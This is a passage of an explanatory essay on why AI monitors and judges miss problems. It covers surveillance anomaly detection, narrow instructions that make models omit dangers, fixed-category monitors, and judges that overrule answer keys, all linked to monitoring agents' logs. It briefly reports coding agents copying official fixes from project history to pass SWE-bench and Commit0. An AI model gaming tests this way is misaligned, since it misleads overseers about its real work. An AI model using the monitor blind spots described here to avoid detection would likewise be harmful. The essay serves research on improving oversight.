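No other prompt gained as much from the list on ShanghaiTech, so the medians give a better idea of the usual effect.

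The precision figures are higher than they would be in real use. According to the frame counts in Danesh Pazho, Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues' *CHAD* (2022), about 40% of ShanghaiTech's test frames are abnormal. In 1,000 clips with that share, the prompt with the list would catch 213 of the 400 abnormal clips and wrongly flag about 50 (8%) of the 600 normal ones. A camera produces 1,200 three-second clips an hour, so at that rate the monitor would raise about 100 false alarms an hour on a quiet day.

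### What the list changed

The model and the clips were the same with and without the list, so the list can't have made the footage clearer. Lucky guesses explain little of the gain, since the model flagged abnormal clips several times as often as normal ones. It must have been able to detect something unusual in many of the clips it had called normal.

The list may have lowered the model's threshold for calling a clip abnormal, or changed what the model took "abnormal" to mean. It may also have told the model what to look for, which would help it find a small bicycle at the edge of the frame. Yao and colleagues conclude that the model's main problem is a lack of "intent", not of "sight". This is probably right for many of the misses, but their experiment can't show whether the list changed the model's definition or improved its search. Asking the model whether each clip contains a bicycle,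 without mentioning anomalies, would help distinguish the two.

Even with the list, the model missed 47% of the abnormal ShanghaiTech clips. It may have failed to see some of the events, particularly those that fill only a frame or two. CHAD also includes pickpocketing and littering, which are hard to see. But failing to see the events can't explain all the misses on CHAD, because another prompt with the same list reached a recall of 31% on the same three-second clips, nearly three times the figure in the table.

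### What counts as abnormal

Many of the events that these collections label abnormal are ordinary elsewhere. ShanghaiTech's abnormal events include running, skateboarding and cycling, as well as fighting, according to *Bounding-Box Trajectories Matter for Video Anomaly Detection* (2026). CHAD's 22 abnormal behaviours include theft and strangling, but also jumping, sleeping and playing with a ball.

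The labels make sense for the detectors that researchers usually test on this footage, which first learn from videos of only normal behaviour. *Multi-Task Learning based Video Anomaly Detection with Attention* (2022) explains that in ShanghaiTech, people walking count as normal, and objects or movements missing from the training videos count as anomalies. A cyclist is an anomaly because nobody cycles in the training videos. Gemini never received those videos and was instructed to treat everyday actions as normal, so it could reasonably answer "normal" for a student on a bicycle.

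*CueBench* (Yu, Cao et al., 2025) distinguishes events that are abnormal almost anywhere, such as vandalism, from events that are abnormal only in some circumstances, such as climbing a cliff without safety gear. A three-second clip often leaves out those circumstances. An agent's monitor has an advantage because it can usually read the task the user set. But an instruction to "flag anything unusual" is still vague, since deleting a folder may be routine in one project and a serious breach in another.

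Given a vague instruction, a model could reasonably call a bicycle normal, but not a fight. Yao and colleagues don't report recall separately for fights and bicycles, so it is unclear how many of the misses were reasonable. UCF-Crime, a collection of 1,900 real surveillance videos, is a clearer test because its anomalies are events such as robbery, arson and road accidents.

### Evidence behind a "no"

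Researchers usually score detectors on UCF-Crime by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots recall against the share of normal cases flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(abnormal score > normal score) + ½ P(scores equal)

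AUC measures sensitivity without depending on any single threshold. A detector that guesses scores 50%, and one that ranks every abnormal frame above every normal one scores 100%.

Song and Lee (2026), in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*, asked four open vision-language models yes-or-no questions about whether footage was abnormal. They scored each answer both by the word alone and by the probability the model had assigned to "yes". Two clips with a 45% and a 2% chance of "yes" both come out as "no", but the probabilities rank the first as more suspicious. On UCF-Crime, average AUC was 72.20% with the words and 85.32% with the probabilities.

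Part of that gap arises because a score with only two values produces many ties. But Song and Lee also analyzed just the inputs for which the models answered "no". Among these, the abnormal inputs still tended to have higher probabilities of "yes" than the normal ones, with an AUC of 71% to 89% across the four models and four benchmarks. The probabilities therefore contained some evidence of anomalies that the models' answers missed.

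A threshold that is too high accounts for part of the loss. When Song and Lee used the correct labels to pick the best threshold for each model, the yes-or-no scores improved but still fell short of the full probabilities. On UCF-Crime, with false alarms limited to 1% of normal frames, recall was 1% with the words and 16% with the probabilities. Operators could therefore catch more by reading the probability where it is available. Asking the model to write a finer score helps less. The models used only about 13 values on a scale that allowed 91.

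*HiProbe-VAD* (Cai, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence of anomalies in a model's internal layers, using a simple classifier trained on a small set of labelled videos. On UCF-Crime, the classifier reached an AUC of 86.72% using the most informative middle layer and 83.21% using the last layer. This suggests that some information fades before the model answers, but another middle layer gave only 78.60%, so the result depends on which layer is used.

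### Steering the model towards crime

Domingos, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models*, call models' tendency to miss or play down crimes a "normality bias". They attribute it partly to training data in which safe, common scenes far outnumber crimes. Models that read agents' action logs similarly tend to assume that each step is valid.

CoAT splits the work between three roles. A vision-language model, the "witness", answers questions about the video. One language model, the "detective", writes the questions, and another, the "supervisor", directs the inquiry. The first questions are neutral and cover, for example, the place, the people or the events. The witness then answers a fixed set of questions about possible crimes, and the supervisor gives a verdict based on both sets of answers.

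Domingos and colleagues measured detection by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On UCF-Crime, asking the vision-language model directly gave an F1 of 40.28%, and the best version of CoAT gave 52.08%. A method that reasons in several independent layers, without the questions about crime, reached 51.73%, so most of the gain on this footage might come from more thorough reasoning, whether or not it focuses on crime. On a smaller set of sharper videos, CoAT raised F1 from 78.88% to between 86% and 89%, but Domingos and colleagues did not try the other reasoning methods there.

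Steering a model towards crime should also make it report crimes that aren't there. Domingos and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and a model can have a fairly high F1 despite many false alarms. In the standard UCF-Crime test set, 140 of the 290 videos contain an anomaly, so a useless monitor that flagged every video would have an F1 of 65% for the abnormal class. The results do show that the best version of CoAT was worse than the direct question at naming the type of crime on UCF-Crime, with an F1 of 42.68% instead of 48.33%.

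*Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025) measured false alarms in four small open models. Adding example images and descriptions to the prompt improved the models' average accuracy on UCF-Crime but tended to raise their false-positive rate. In a separate test on videos of fights and ordinary scenes, the same models had false-positive rates of 8.5% to 24.5% without any examples. Models that rarely raise an alarm when given a vague instruction can raise too many when asked about a particular kind of event.

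Naming the anomalies also works only for those someone has thought of. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models*, avoided listing anomalies by having a model examine the surroundings, the objects and the timing separately. This worked better than asking a single question about the whole video, on both UCF-Crime and a collection of synthetic videos. An agent's monitor could similarly check files, permissions and messages separately, without a list of every way to misuse them.

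### NOVA: comparing the scene with a normal one

Expectations can also help a detector. *NOVA* (Yin, Kao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that represents what is normal and measures how far each frame departs from it. The system uses an encoder to turn pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, then calculates how similar a frame is to a description instead of asking a model to judge the frame.

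Before NOVA sees any video, a language model writes 20 descriptions of each of the 13 kinds of anomaly in UCF-Crime, and 20 normal descriptions to go with each kind. The normal descriptions include calm scenes such as a quiet, empty hallway. They leave out actions that look like crimes, such as sparring, because these would blur the contrast. For each frame, NOVA calculates *A*, the average similarity to the closest half of the abnormal descriptions, and *N*, the same for the normal ones. It then combines them:

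*x* = (0.9*A* − *N*) / 0.03

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Suppose that *A* is 0.20. If *N* is 0.21, *x* is −1 and the frame scores 0.27. If *N* is 0.15, *x* is +1 and the frame scores 0.73. These figures are invented, but they show that a frame's score can rise because the frame looks less normal, even if it looks no more like a crime. NOVA calculates a score for each of the 13 kinds and keeps the highest.

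NOVA also makes a normal reference from the video itself, by averaging 32 frames sampled from its opening. Frames that already look suspicious count for less in the average. Yin and colleagues added the components step by step:

| What NOVA uses | AUC on UCF-Crime |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of anomalies only | 72.50% |
| Adding ordinary normal descriptions | 85.62% |
| Removing ambiguous actions from the normal descriptions | 88.79% |
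| Adding the video's opening frames | 89.54% |
| Adding adjustments for motion | 89.86% |

The largest gain, 13 points, came from giving the system something normal to compare with. The opening frames added less than one point, so the result mainly supports using general descriptions of normality rather than a detailed model of each scene. NOVA still needs a list of anomalies. A rival system, ASK-Hint, reached 89.83% by giving a vision-language model structured prompts, so comparison with normality isn't the only way to get such a score.

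### Comparing with an expectation and answering from it

NOVA and a model that overlooks a robbery may have similar expectations about what a shop normally looks like. But NOVA compares its expectation with the frame, so its score changes when the frame changes, while a model that answers from its expectation alone would give the same answer whatever the frame showed.

Bayes' rule explains why the comparison helps. In the earlier example of an agent that deletes files, the blank approval field was 1,000 times more likely if the deletion was unauthorised. That ratio depends on how rarely the field is blank in normal logs. If blanks were common there, another one would be weak evidence. So a monitor needs to know what normal logs look like to recognise the blank as suspicious. But if it uses that knowledge to fill in "approved", the field's usual value, it loses the evidence.

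A monitor could first write down what a normal run of the task should contain, then copy out what the log contains and list the differences. This might not work even though NOVA succeeded, because NOVA always runs its comparison as a fixed calculation, while a language model told to compare may still answer from memory. In tests by Vo and colleagues, models shown a normal animal beside an altered one usually failed to report that the number of legs differed.

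A comparison also depends on the quality of the expectation behind it. Rashidi (2026), in *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, built simple detectors that learned how normal frames looked in one collection of footage. Their average AUC was 70.4% on test footage from the same collection and 49.9%, no better than chance, on footage from others. An unfamiliar background could make normal frames look abnormal. Danesh Pazho and colleagues had more success with a detector that used only people's body poses. Its AUC on ShanghaiTech was 74.1% after training on that dataset and 72.8% after training on CHAD. Expectations about how people move seem to carry over to a new place better than expectations about how the whole picture looks. By the same reasoning, an agent's monitor may do better with expectations about permissions and approvals than with expectations about how a typical log is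 worded.

NOVA takes its expectation from the video itself, and its visual reference stays the same until the end, so it can't adapt if normal behaviour gradually changes. It also assumes that the video mostly starts out normal. A monitor that similarly learned what was normal from the first steps of an agent's run would have trouble with an agent that broke the rules from the start. Earlier runs of the same task would be a safer reference, if someone had checked them.

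## Dangers that the model was not asked about

Listing the kinds of anomaly helped the surveillance model find the events on the list. But a narrow instruction can lead a model to leave out whatever the instruction doesn't cover, even if it matters more. A model asked to assess a small lump in one lung may describe the lump well and never mention that the other lung has collapsed.

Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, measured how often this happens. The study gave each model the same input under a narrow instruction and under an open one, and checked whether the answers mentioned a danger that the narrow instruction didn't cover. For each input, the gap is:

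gap = R(open) − R(narrow)

R is 1 if the answer mentions the danger and 0 if it doesn't. The average includes only inputs where R(open) is 1, because a model that misses a danger even under the open instruction may be unable to detect it. Suppose a model reports the danger in 50 inputs under the open instruction, and in 20 of those 50 under the narrow one. Its average gap is then 30/50, or 0.6.

The open instruction makes the result informative. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested for oversights of this kind, using multiple-choice questions about short stories. The models ignored a relevant clue in 9% to 21% of cases, but *MixRea* had no open condition, so it is hard to tell whether the narrow question caused this or the models would have missed the clue anyway.

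### A lung nodule and a second finding

Shin wrote 64 short radiology texts by combining eight descriptions of a lung nodule (a small lump) with eight life-threatening findings. One of these findings was tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air collapses a lung and presses on the heart. Shin stated each danger in words, so the models didn't have to find it in a picture.

The open instruction was to "report all clinically significant findings". One narrow instruction asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. A stricter one told the model to report the nodule and nothing else. Four models read all 64 texts, and three flagship models read 24 of them. Under the open instruction, all seven reported the danger in about 100% of the texts.

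| Model | Danger reported: detailed work-up | Danger reported: only the nodule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83–96% | 83–96% |

The range for Opus 4.8 covers both narrow instructions. GPT-5's figure for the work-up comes from only nine texts, because the model often used its whole output limit on reasoning and returned an empty answer.

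Neither size nor reasoning kept the models from leaving out dangers. GPT-4o left out as much as the smaller GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5, which reasons before answering, left out every danger. The company that trained the model seems to matter more, since Anthropic's three models reported far more dangers in their work-ups than the other four did, but seven models are too few to be sure.

Opus 4.8 described one collapsed lung as "a critical finding that I can't ethically ignore despite the nodule-only request". Shin then tried a stricter instruction, which forbade any mention of other findings or safety caveats and counted such a mention as a failure. Opus 4.8 still reported 96% of the dangers. So a model can keep reporting dangers under a narrow instruction, although it is unclear what in its training caused this.

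Two AI judges, GPT-4o mini and Haiku 4.5, decided whether each answer mentioned the danger. The study also tested both models, but rescoring Haiku's answers without Haiku as a judge changed no rate by more than five points. Shin, the study's only author, spot-checked the judges' decisions, but no panel of doctors reviewed them.

A more serious problem is that the judges read only the first 1,500 characters of each answer, so they could have missed a warning at the end of a long work-up. When Shin repeated the work-up test three weeks later and gave the judges the full answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini reported about 20% of the dangers instead of 8% or 9%. The models may have changed between the tests, but the later figure is probably the better estimate. Even by that estimate, both models omitted about 80% of the dangers while completing the work-up about 90% of the time.

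The effect was weaker in 36 texts about driving. When the models had to report the status of the vehicle ahead, they also mentioned a second hazard, such as a child entering the road, in 58% to 97% of cases. Shin attributes the weaker effect to the hazards being more obvious, but the two sets of texts also differ in subject and wording, which could also explain it.

The length of the answer seems to matter too. In another test, Shin added between zero and three specific questions about the nodule to a general request for a report. Without these questions, the models always mentioned the danger, and their answers averaged 1,770 characters. With one question, answers averaged 189 characters and almost never mentioned the danger. With three, answers averaged 1,046 characters and Haiku mentioned the danger 88% of the time, but the two OpenAI models still never did. A monitor that is allowed to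 answer only 0 or 1, like the surveillance model, cannot mention anything else.

### Counting ribs

For the image test, Shin made 48 pictures from 12 chest images by placing either a yellow star or a translucent disc over the left or right lung. The narrow instruction was to count the pairs of ribs carefully, and the open one was to describe everything, "including anything unexpected or artificial".

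While counting ribs, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star or the disc. Haiku mentioned the star in 50% of its answers and Sonnet in 54%. With the open instruction, the four models mentioned the star in 79% to 96% of their answers.

That open instruction is a strong hint that something is there. To measure how often it led to false reports, Shin showed the models 11 of the images without a star or disc. GPT-4o described an artificial object in four of them, so some of its correct reports may have been guesses. But it reported the object in 86% of the matching images that had one, too often for guessing to explain. No model reported a nonexistent object when asked to count ribs.

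Shin later found that two of the 12 images were copies of others, one was an anatomical drawing and one was a photograph of X-ray equipment. On the eight remaining X-rays, GPT-4o's gap for the star was 94 points, compared with 96 for the full set. The mistakes therefore barely affect the main result, but eight images are a small sample.

The test also used a star on a lung X-ray instead of a real disease. In a pilot with unaltered X-rays, one model reported an enlarged heart when given the open instruction but left it out when asked to count ribs. Shin could not measure how often this happened, because the judges disagreed about the findings and some models refused to read the images.

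### The gorilla experiments

Shin modelled the rib-counting test on research into inattentional blindness, people's failure to notice something plainly visible while they concentrate on something else. In the best-known experiment, Simons and Chabris (*Gorillas in our midst*, 1999) showed 192 people a 75-second film of two teams passing basketballs. Each viewer counted the passes made by either the team in white or the team in black. Partway through, a person in a gorilla suit or a woman with an umbrella walked among the players for five seconds.

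Overall, 46% of the viewers missed the event, and they missed it more often when the counting was harder. The gorilla was black, and 73% of those watching the white team missed it, compared with 42% of those watching the black team. The task thus affected both how much attention people had to spare and which unexpected things they noticed.

Experts make the same kind of mistake. Shin cites an experiment by Drew, Võ and Wolfe in which 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a matchbook-sized image of a gorilla that the researchers had added. Many had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a case closer to ordinary practice, in which 11 of 12 ophthalmologists who had to rule out a melanoma missed signs of iron poisoning from a metal object.

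### Is the model just obeying?

The models may have left out the danger only because they were told to discuss the nodule. Shin replies that the people who missed the gorilla were also following instructions, since the experimenters had told them to count passes. On this view, obedience is not a rival explanation, because the instruction is what narrows attention. The open instruction is then like a trial in which people have nothing to count, and it shows that the danger could be found.

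But the two kinds of experiment measure misses differently. After the film, Simons and Chabris asked viewers whether they had noticed anything unusual, then asked more direct questions, ending with whether they had seen a gorilla walk across the screen. A viewer who had seen it but kept quiet in order to count could say so then. Shin's narrow condition had no such follow-up, so a model that registered the star but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. The condition therefore doesn't meet the requirement set by Hults and colleagues that a test of inattentional blindness ask directly about the object or record an action that clearly reveals noticing.

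Adding the question wouldn't fully solve this, because the model, unlike a viewer of the film, can look again when it answers. A better test would train a linear probe to detect the star, like the one used on the five-legged animals, and apply it while the model counts ribs. If the probe detected the star, the information would at least have been available inside the model when it left the star out.

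Human misses are also partly failures to report, since people who deny noticing an object still do better than chance when asked where it was. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some may worry that admitting they saw the object would make them look inattentive to their task. People and models may therefore be more alike than the direct questions imply, but it is harder to conclude that either failed to see an object because they didn't mention it.

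The reply doesn't work for the instruction to report only the nodule. A radiologist who saw the collapsed lung and followed that instruction would leave it out too, so a score of 0% is evidence of obedience and doesn't measure attention. The viewers of the gorilla film, by contrast, were free to mention the gorilla. Haiku and Sonnet mentioned about half the dangers in a detailed work-up and none under the restrictive instruction, so for many texts the instruction alone must have stopped them from mentioning the danger.

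The work-up request is a fairer test because it forbade nothing, and anyone who made it would want to hear about a collapsed lung. Shin argues that obedience makes the problem worse, because a model that carries out a badly chosen task more faithfully will leave out the danger more reliably. That argument is sound whether or not the model's failure resembles human inattentional blindness.

Some models seem to notice problems that they then leave out of their final answers. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models about 650 pictures with tasks that had a hidden flaw, such as an instruction to put away "the computer" when there were several on the desk. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, the reasoning identified the flaw 40.9% of the time, but the final answer did so only 17.7% of the time. The gap was about 15 percentage points for OpenAI's o3 and almost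 zero for four smaller open models. A reviewer who reads only a monitor's verdict could therefore miss a problem that the monitor had already written down in its reasoning.

### How this differs from a strong prior

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs makes this mistake even when the question is about the legs. Warnings and repeated questions help only a little. In the radiology texts, by contrast, one open question gets the model to report nearly every danger it had left out. Its answer to the narrow question may also have been correct in everything it said about the nodule.

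Here the task shapes what the models expect the reader to want to know. A belief that collapsed lungs are rare can't explain the gap by itself, because the text is the same under both instructions. The open instruction may make a second finding seem somewhat more likely, but these texts stated the danger outright, so the models hardly needed that hint.

The monitor that reported the freed disk space but not the blank approval field has the same fault. The fix is to ask it a different question rather than to improve its perception or its estimate of the base rate.

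However, a direct question doesn't always get a model to report what it left out. Yan and colleagues found that o3 identified 31% of the hidden flaws when given only the task, and 83% when a yes-or-no question pointed to the type of flaw. GPT-4o recognised only 29% of the contradictions even with such a question. Every picture in the set had a flaw, so a model that tends to report problems would also score well without looking closely.

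### A second model with an open question

Shin tested a remedy on 24 of the radiology texts. GPT-4o mini wrote a narrow report on each, and none mentioned the danger. Shin then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 each report with the original text and told it to flag any critical finding the report had left out. It flagged the missing danger in all 24 cases.

A reviewer that raised an alert on every text would also have scored 100%. To rule this out, Shin ran the same process on 24 matching texts without a second danger. Sonnet raised a false alert on three of them, or 12.5%. In one, it disputed the follow-up advice for the nodule, and in the other two, it objected that the report had left out normal or stable findings. It didn't invent an acute finding in any of the three.

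That is a good result for a small test, but 24 successes in a row are compatible with a true miss rate of around 12%. The false alerts would also be a burden where dangers are rare. If the reviewer caught every danger and wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless cases, it would raise about 1,250 false alerts for every real one at the deletion example's rate of one in 10,000. Someone would have to rank the alerts by severity, or a further check would have to remove the minor complaints.

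It is also unclear how much the second model contributed. GPT-4o mini reported nearly all the dangers itself under the open instruction, so asking it again with an open question might have worked as well. A different model would be more useful when the first can't recognise the problem at all. For doctors, Hults and colleagues suggest extra review by people with different expectations or goals, which changes both the question and the reviewer.

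Any model that does the second review needs the original input. If Sonnet had received only GPT-4o mini's reports, it could not have detected a collapsed lung that was missing from them. For the same reason, a second monitor should read the agent's log and not just the first monitor's summary.

### Monitors with a fixed list of offences

Suppose a monitor is asked whether an agent's log shows stolen data, deleted backups or disabled security software. The agent did none of these, but it gave a stranger access to the company's calendar. The monitor could correctly answer "no" to all three questions. Shin didn't test agent logs, so the size of the effect there is unknown. But the radiology results suggest that the monitor could fail to mention the stranger's access, even if it would have reported it in response to an open question.

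In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A judge marked each conversation on whether the agent had understood the customer's intent, kept to the brand's tone and personalised its service. Human reviewers found 30 recurring defects, and half of them, such as losing track of what was in the cart, fitted no category on the judge's form.

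The judge could also write a free-text note about a suspected bug, and did so in 125 of 220 test conversations. In 114 of these, the note described a problem with the cart or with confirming the order, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes stopped a conversation from passing, because the automatic pass-or-fail check depended only on crashes and a few fixed rules. The "one in five" of the title is therefore a poor measure of what the judge detected. Zhang and colleagues sorted the notes by keyword, so it is less certain how many described real defects, but the free-text field clearly let the judge record observations that didn't fit its categories.

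Making a monitor's list of dangers longer is only a partial solution. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), researchers took medical answers and planted errors that the fixed marking criteria did not cover. Adding criteria for those errors caught some of them, but the new criteria also flagged original answers with no planted errors. A monitor could keep its list and also be asked a separate open question, just as a check of whether an agent finished its task can come with a separate check for side effects.

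Even an open-ended question reveals a danger only if the model recognises it. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair known software bugs. Some agents looked up the official repair in the project's history and copied it. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called such a lookup "a routine investigation step" and recognised the cheating only after reading a report about the trick. Such cheating is harder to recognise as a danger than a collapsed lung is, because looking through a project's history is usually harmless.

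Zhong and colleagues therefore built a tool that groups similar actions from many runs, finds those that are much more common in one set of runs than in others, and shows them to a person instead of asking a model whether they are suspicious. On another coding test, Commit0, the tool revealed that agents were copying the original code from the project's history. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50% to 18.8%. Because the tool relies on differences between sets of runs, it would miss a trick that every agent used equally often.

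## Judges that trust their own beliefs and familiar wording

A model may answer from memory even when it has the right question and all the evidence it needs. Judges are a good test of this because the evidence can be as short as one printed name, so a wrong grade is unlikely to come from misreading.

Many benchmarks have an answer key. The judge receives a question, the key's answer (the reference) and another model's answer (the candidate), and decides whether the candidate agrees with the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true references with false ones to test whether judges would still grade by the reference. In practice, a judge's beliefs can also conflict with the standard it is given, because an answer key can be newer than the judge's training, and a company's rules for its agents can differ from what is usual elsewhere.

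### Grading by a false answer key

One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The true reference is Shere Khan, and the false one is Bing Russell, an American actor. Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o write a sentence giving each answer, which makes four pairings:

| Reference | Candidate's answer | Right grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
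| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

A judge that compares the candidate with the reference gets all four right. A judge that ignores the reference and grades from memory gets the first two right and the last two wrong, so it scores 100% with true references and 0% with false ones. Guessing gives 50% with either kind of reference.

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges on about 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open, PopQA and SciQ, and about 450 from FreshQA. SciQ covers science, and FreshQA includes questions whose answers change over time. In a "random swap", the false reference came from another question in the same dataset and was of the same type, such as a person for a person. In a "plausible swap", GPT-5 invented a believable mistake, such as that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes.

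Every judge did worse with random swaps on every dataset, and the drop was largest on SciQ for all except GPT-5. The table shows seven judges' results on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns split the results for false references into the two pairings.

| Judge | Accuracy, true reference | Accuracy, false reference | True answer rightly failed | Matching false answer rightly passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
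| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 42.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 85.5% | 14.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 83.9% | 14.7% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% | 74.6% | 94.4% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 91.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3% | 58.3% | 24.0% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 91.8% | 98.8% |

GPT-4o's grading was far from random, even though its 49.8% looks like guessing. When the reference was false, it marked nearly every answer wrong, as if an answer had to agree with both the reference and its own memory. The small reasoning model instead marked nearly every answer correct, as if agreeing with either one was enough. Llama 3.3 70B came closest to grading from memory alone.

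A monitor could make both kinds of mistake when a company's rules depart from common practice. If the rules forbid agents to read a shared calendar, which most companies allow, a monitor that relies on what is usual will miss violations, just as the small reasoning model accepted true answers that contradicted the key. If the rules tell an agent to delete a test database every night, the monitor may raise a false alarm each time, just as GPT-4o rejected answers that matched the key. Lee and colleagues tested only factual questions with short references, so their figures don't predict how often a monitor would make either mistake.

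The drops were smaller on other material. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible swaps on SciQ and from 98.0% to 70.9% with random swaps on PopQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that PopQA is easier because most of its questions are "who" questions, which still make sense after one person's name replaces another's.

### Is the judge's belief the cause?

To test whether the judge's own belief causes the failure, Lee and colleagues ran a control in which the swapped reference agreed with that belief. They asked each judge the questions without a reference, kept those on which its answer differed from the dataset's, and made the judge's answer the new reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the dataset has "separationism". On NQ-Open, accuracy with these swapped references was nearly the same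 as with the originals, so swapping a reference doesn't by itself confuse a judge.

However, the control is weaker evidence about belief than it seems. In the control, the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that trusts its memory should have done worse with the original references than with the swapped ones. The judges did about equally well with both, perhaps because they were unsure of their answers to these questions, or because the two answers were often close in meaning, as "secularism" and "separationism" are.

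Two other comparisons support the explanation better. Judges lost more accuracy when the false reference was a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it was an obscure one, probably because they had learned enough about Elizabeth II in training to rule her out confidently. They also lost more on facts that never change than on facts that change quickly. The smaller loss on fast-changing facts is somewhat reassuring, because a correct answer key is most likely to contradict what a judge learned in training if the fact has changed since then.

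A judge could also have good reason to distrust the reference. The standard prompt didn't explain what to do if the reference looked wrong, and "Bing Russell" looks like a mistake. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only the reference, even if it differed from what it knew, the gap between true and false references shrank by 30% to 40% with random swaps. On SciQ, it fell from 48.7 points to 34.1. Confusion about the task explains part of the failure, but GPT-4o still often disobeyed an explicit instruction.

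Even if the key is wrong, a grade of "incorrect" is a poor way to report it. The reader can't tell whether the judge objected to the candidate or to the key, and so doesn't know which one to fix.

### Reasoning helps some judges

Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before grading widened the gap on SciQ with random swaps from 48.7 to 66.2 points. With plausible swaps, it narrowed the gap on all four datasets, for example from 22.0 to 17.8 points on SciQ and from 10.9 to 2.3 points on PopQA. Explanations thus seem to do the most harm when the reference is absurd.

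Lee and colleagues read 50 explanations from cases in which GPT-4o graded correctly when it gave no explanation but incorrectly when it gave one. In all 50, GPT-4o used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. In the Mowgli example, it noted that the candidate had repeated the reference, called the reference incorrect, and failed the candidate because it believed the answer should be Shere Khan. It had therefore compared the two names correctly before grading from memory. This is clearer evidence of overruling than the altered photographs, where a model may have failed to count the legs.

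Models trained to reason did better than GPT-4o when it was asked to explain itself. With false references on SciQ, Qwen-3-30B scored 49.3% and its reasoning version scored 85.2%. The two versions were trained differently, so reasoning before grading may not explain the whole gain. The 4-billion-parameter versions differed by less than four points on SciQ, but on PopQA the reasoning version scored 95.9% and the other scored 86.7%. Without reasoning, the larger Qwen-3 model scored lower on SciQ than the smaller one.

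GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on the other datasets. When it erred on SciQ with a false reference, it usually passed a true answer that contradicted the reference. This happened in about 8% of such cases. Some of these were probably ordinary errors, because it also passed about 5% of false answers when the reference was true.

### Does a newer model do worse?

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about a later model, GPT-5.2. They first found out what each of six models believed about questions with more than one defensible answer, such as the most common occupation in a village called Kodimunai. They then gave each model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly.

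In one task, the model had to answer a multiple-choice question using only the passage. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with passages that agreed with its belief. In the full results, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy fell further, from 87.4% to 41.6%, although Sun and colleagues call GPT-5.2's gap the largest among the models.

In another task, GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its belief, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it absurdly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. In the last case GPT-5.2 relied too much on the passage, but a judge that relied on its reference in the same way would grade correctly. If anything, then, the drop suggests that the problem with judges may ease in stronger models, although Sun and colleagues take it as a sign that the problem may get worse.

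Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o, not GPT-5.2, as the judge on 50 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and people, and 0.90 between people. In one case where GPT-4o and people disagreed, the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The candidate answered yes but repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil, and GPT-4o failed it because the advice was dangerous.

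The two studies also set tasks of different difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' test, the judge only had to compare a sentence with a short reference. In Sun and colleagues' passage task, GPT-5.2 had to work out which of four options a possibly absurd text supported. Contradictions did little harm when models only had to copy the relevant sentence from the passage. Comparing two short answers is probably closer to copying, and reading an agent's long log is probably closer to the multiple-choice task. Sun and colleagues also don't state how much reasoning GPT-5.2 did, which makes it harder to compare with GPT-5.

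So a strong reasoning model can follow a short reference that contradicts what it learned in training, and GPT-5 nearly always did. Such a model may still misreport a long record of something implausible, and GPT-5.2's 31-point drop is a reason to test this separately. Neither result shows that newer models are worse judges.

### Perplexity, a measure of familiarity

Judges can also be swayed by how an answer is worded. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to a particular model. The usual measure is perplexity:

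perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of log *p*)

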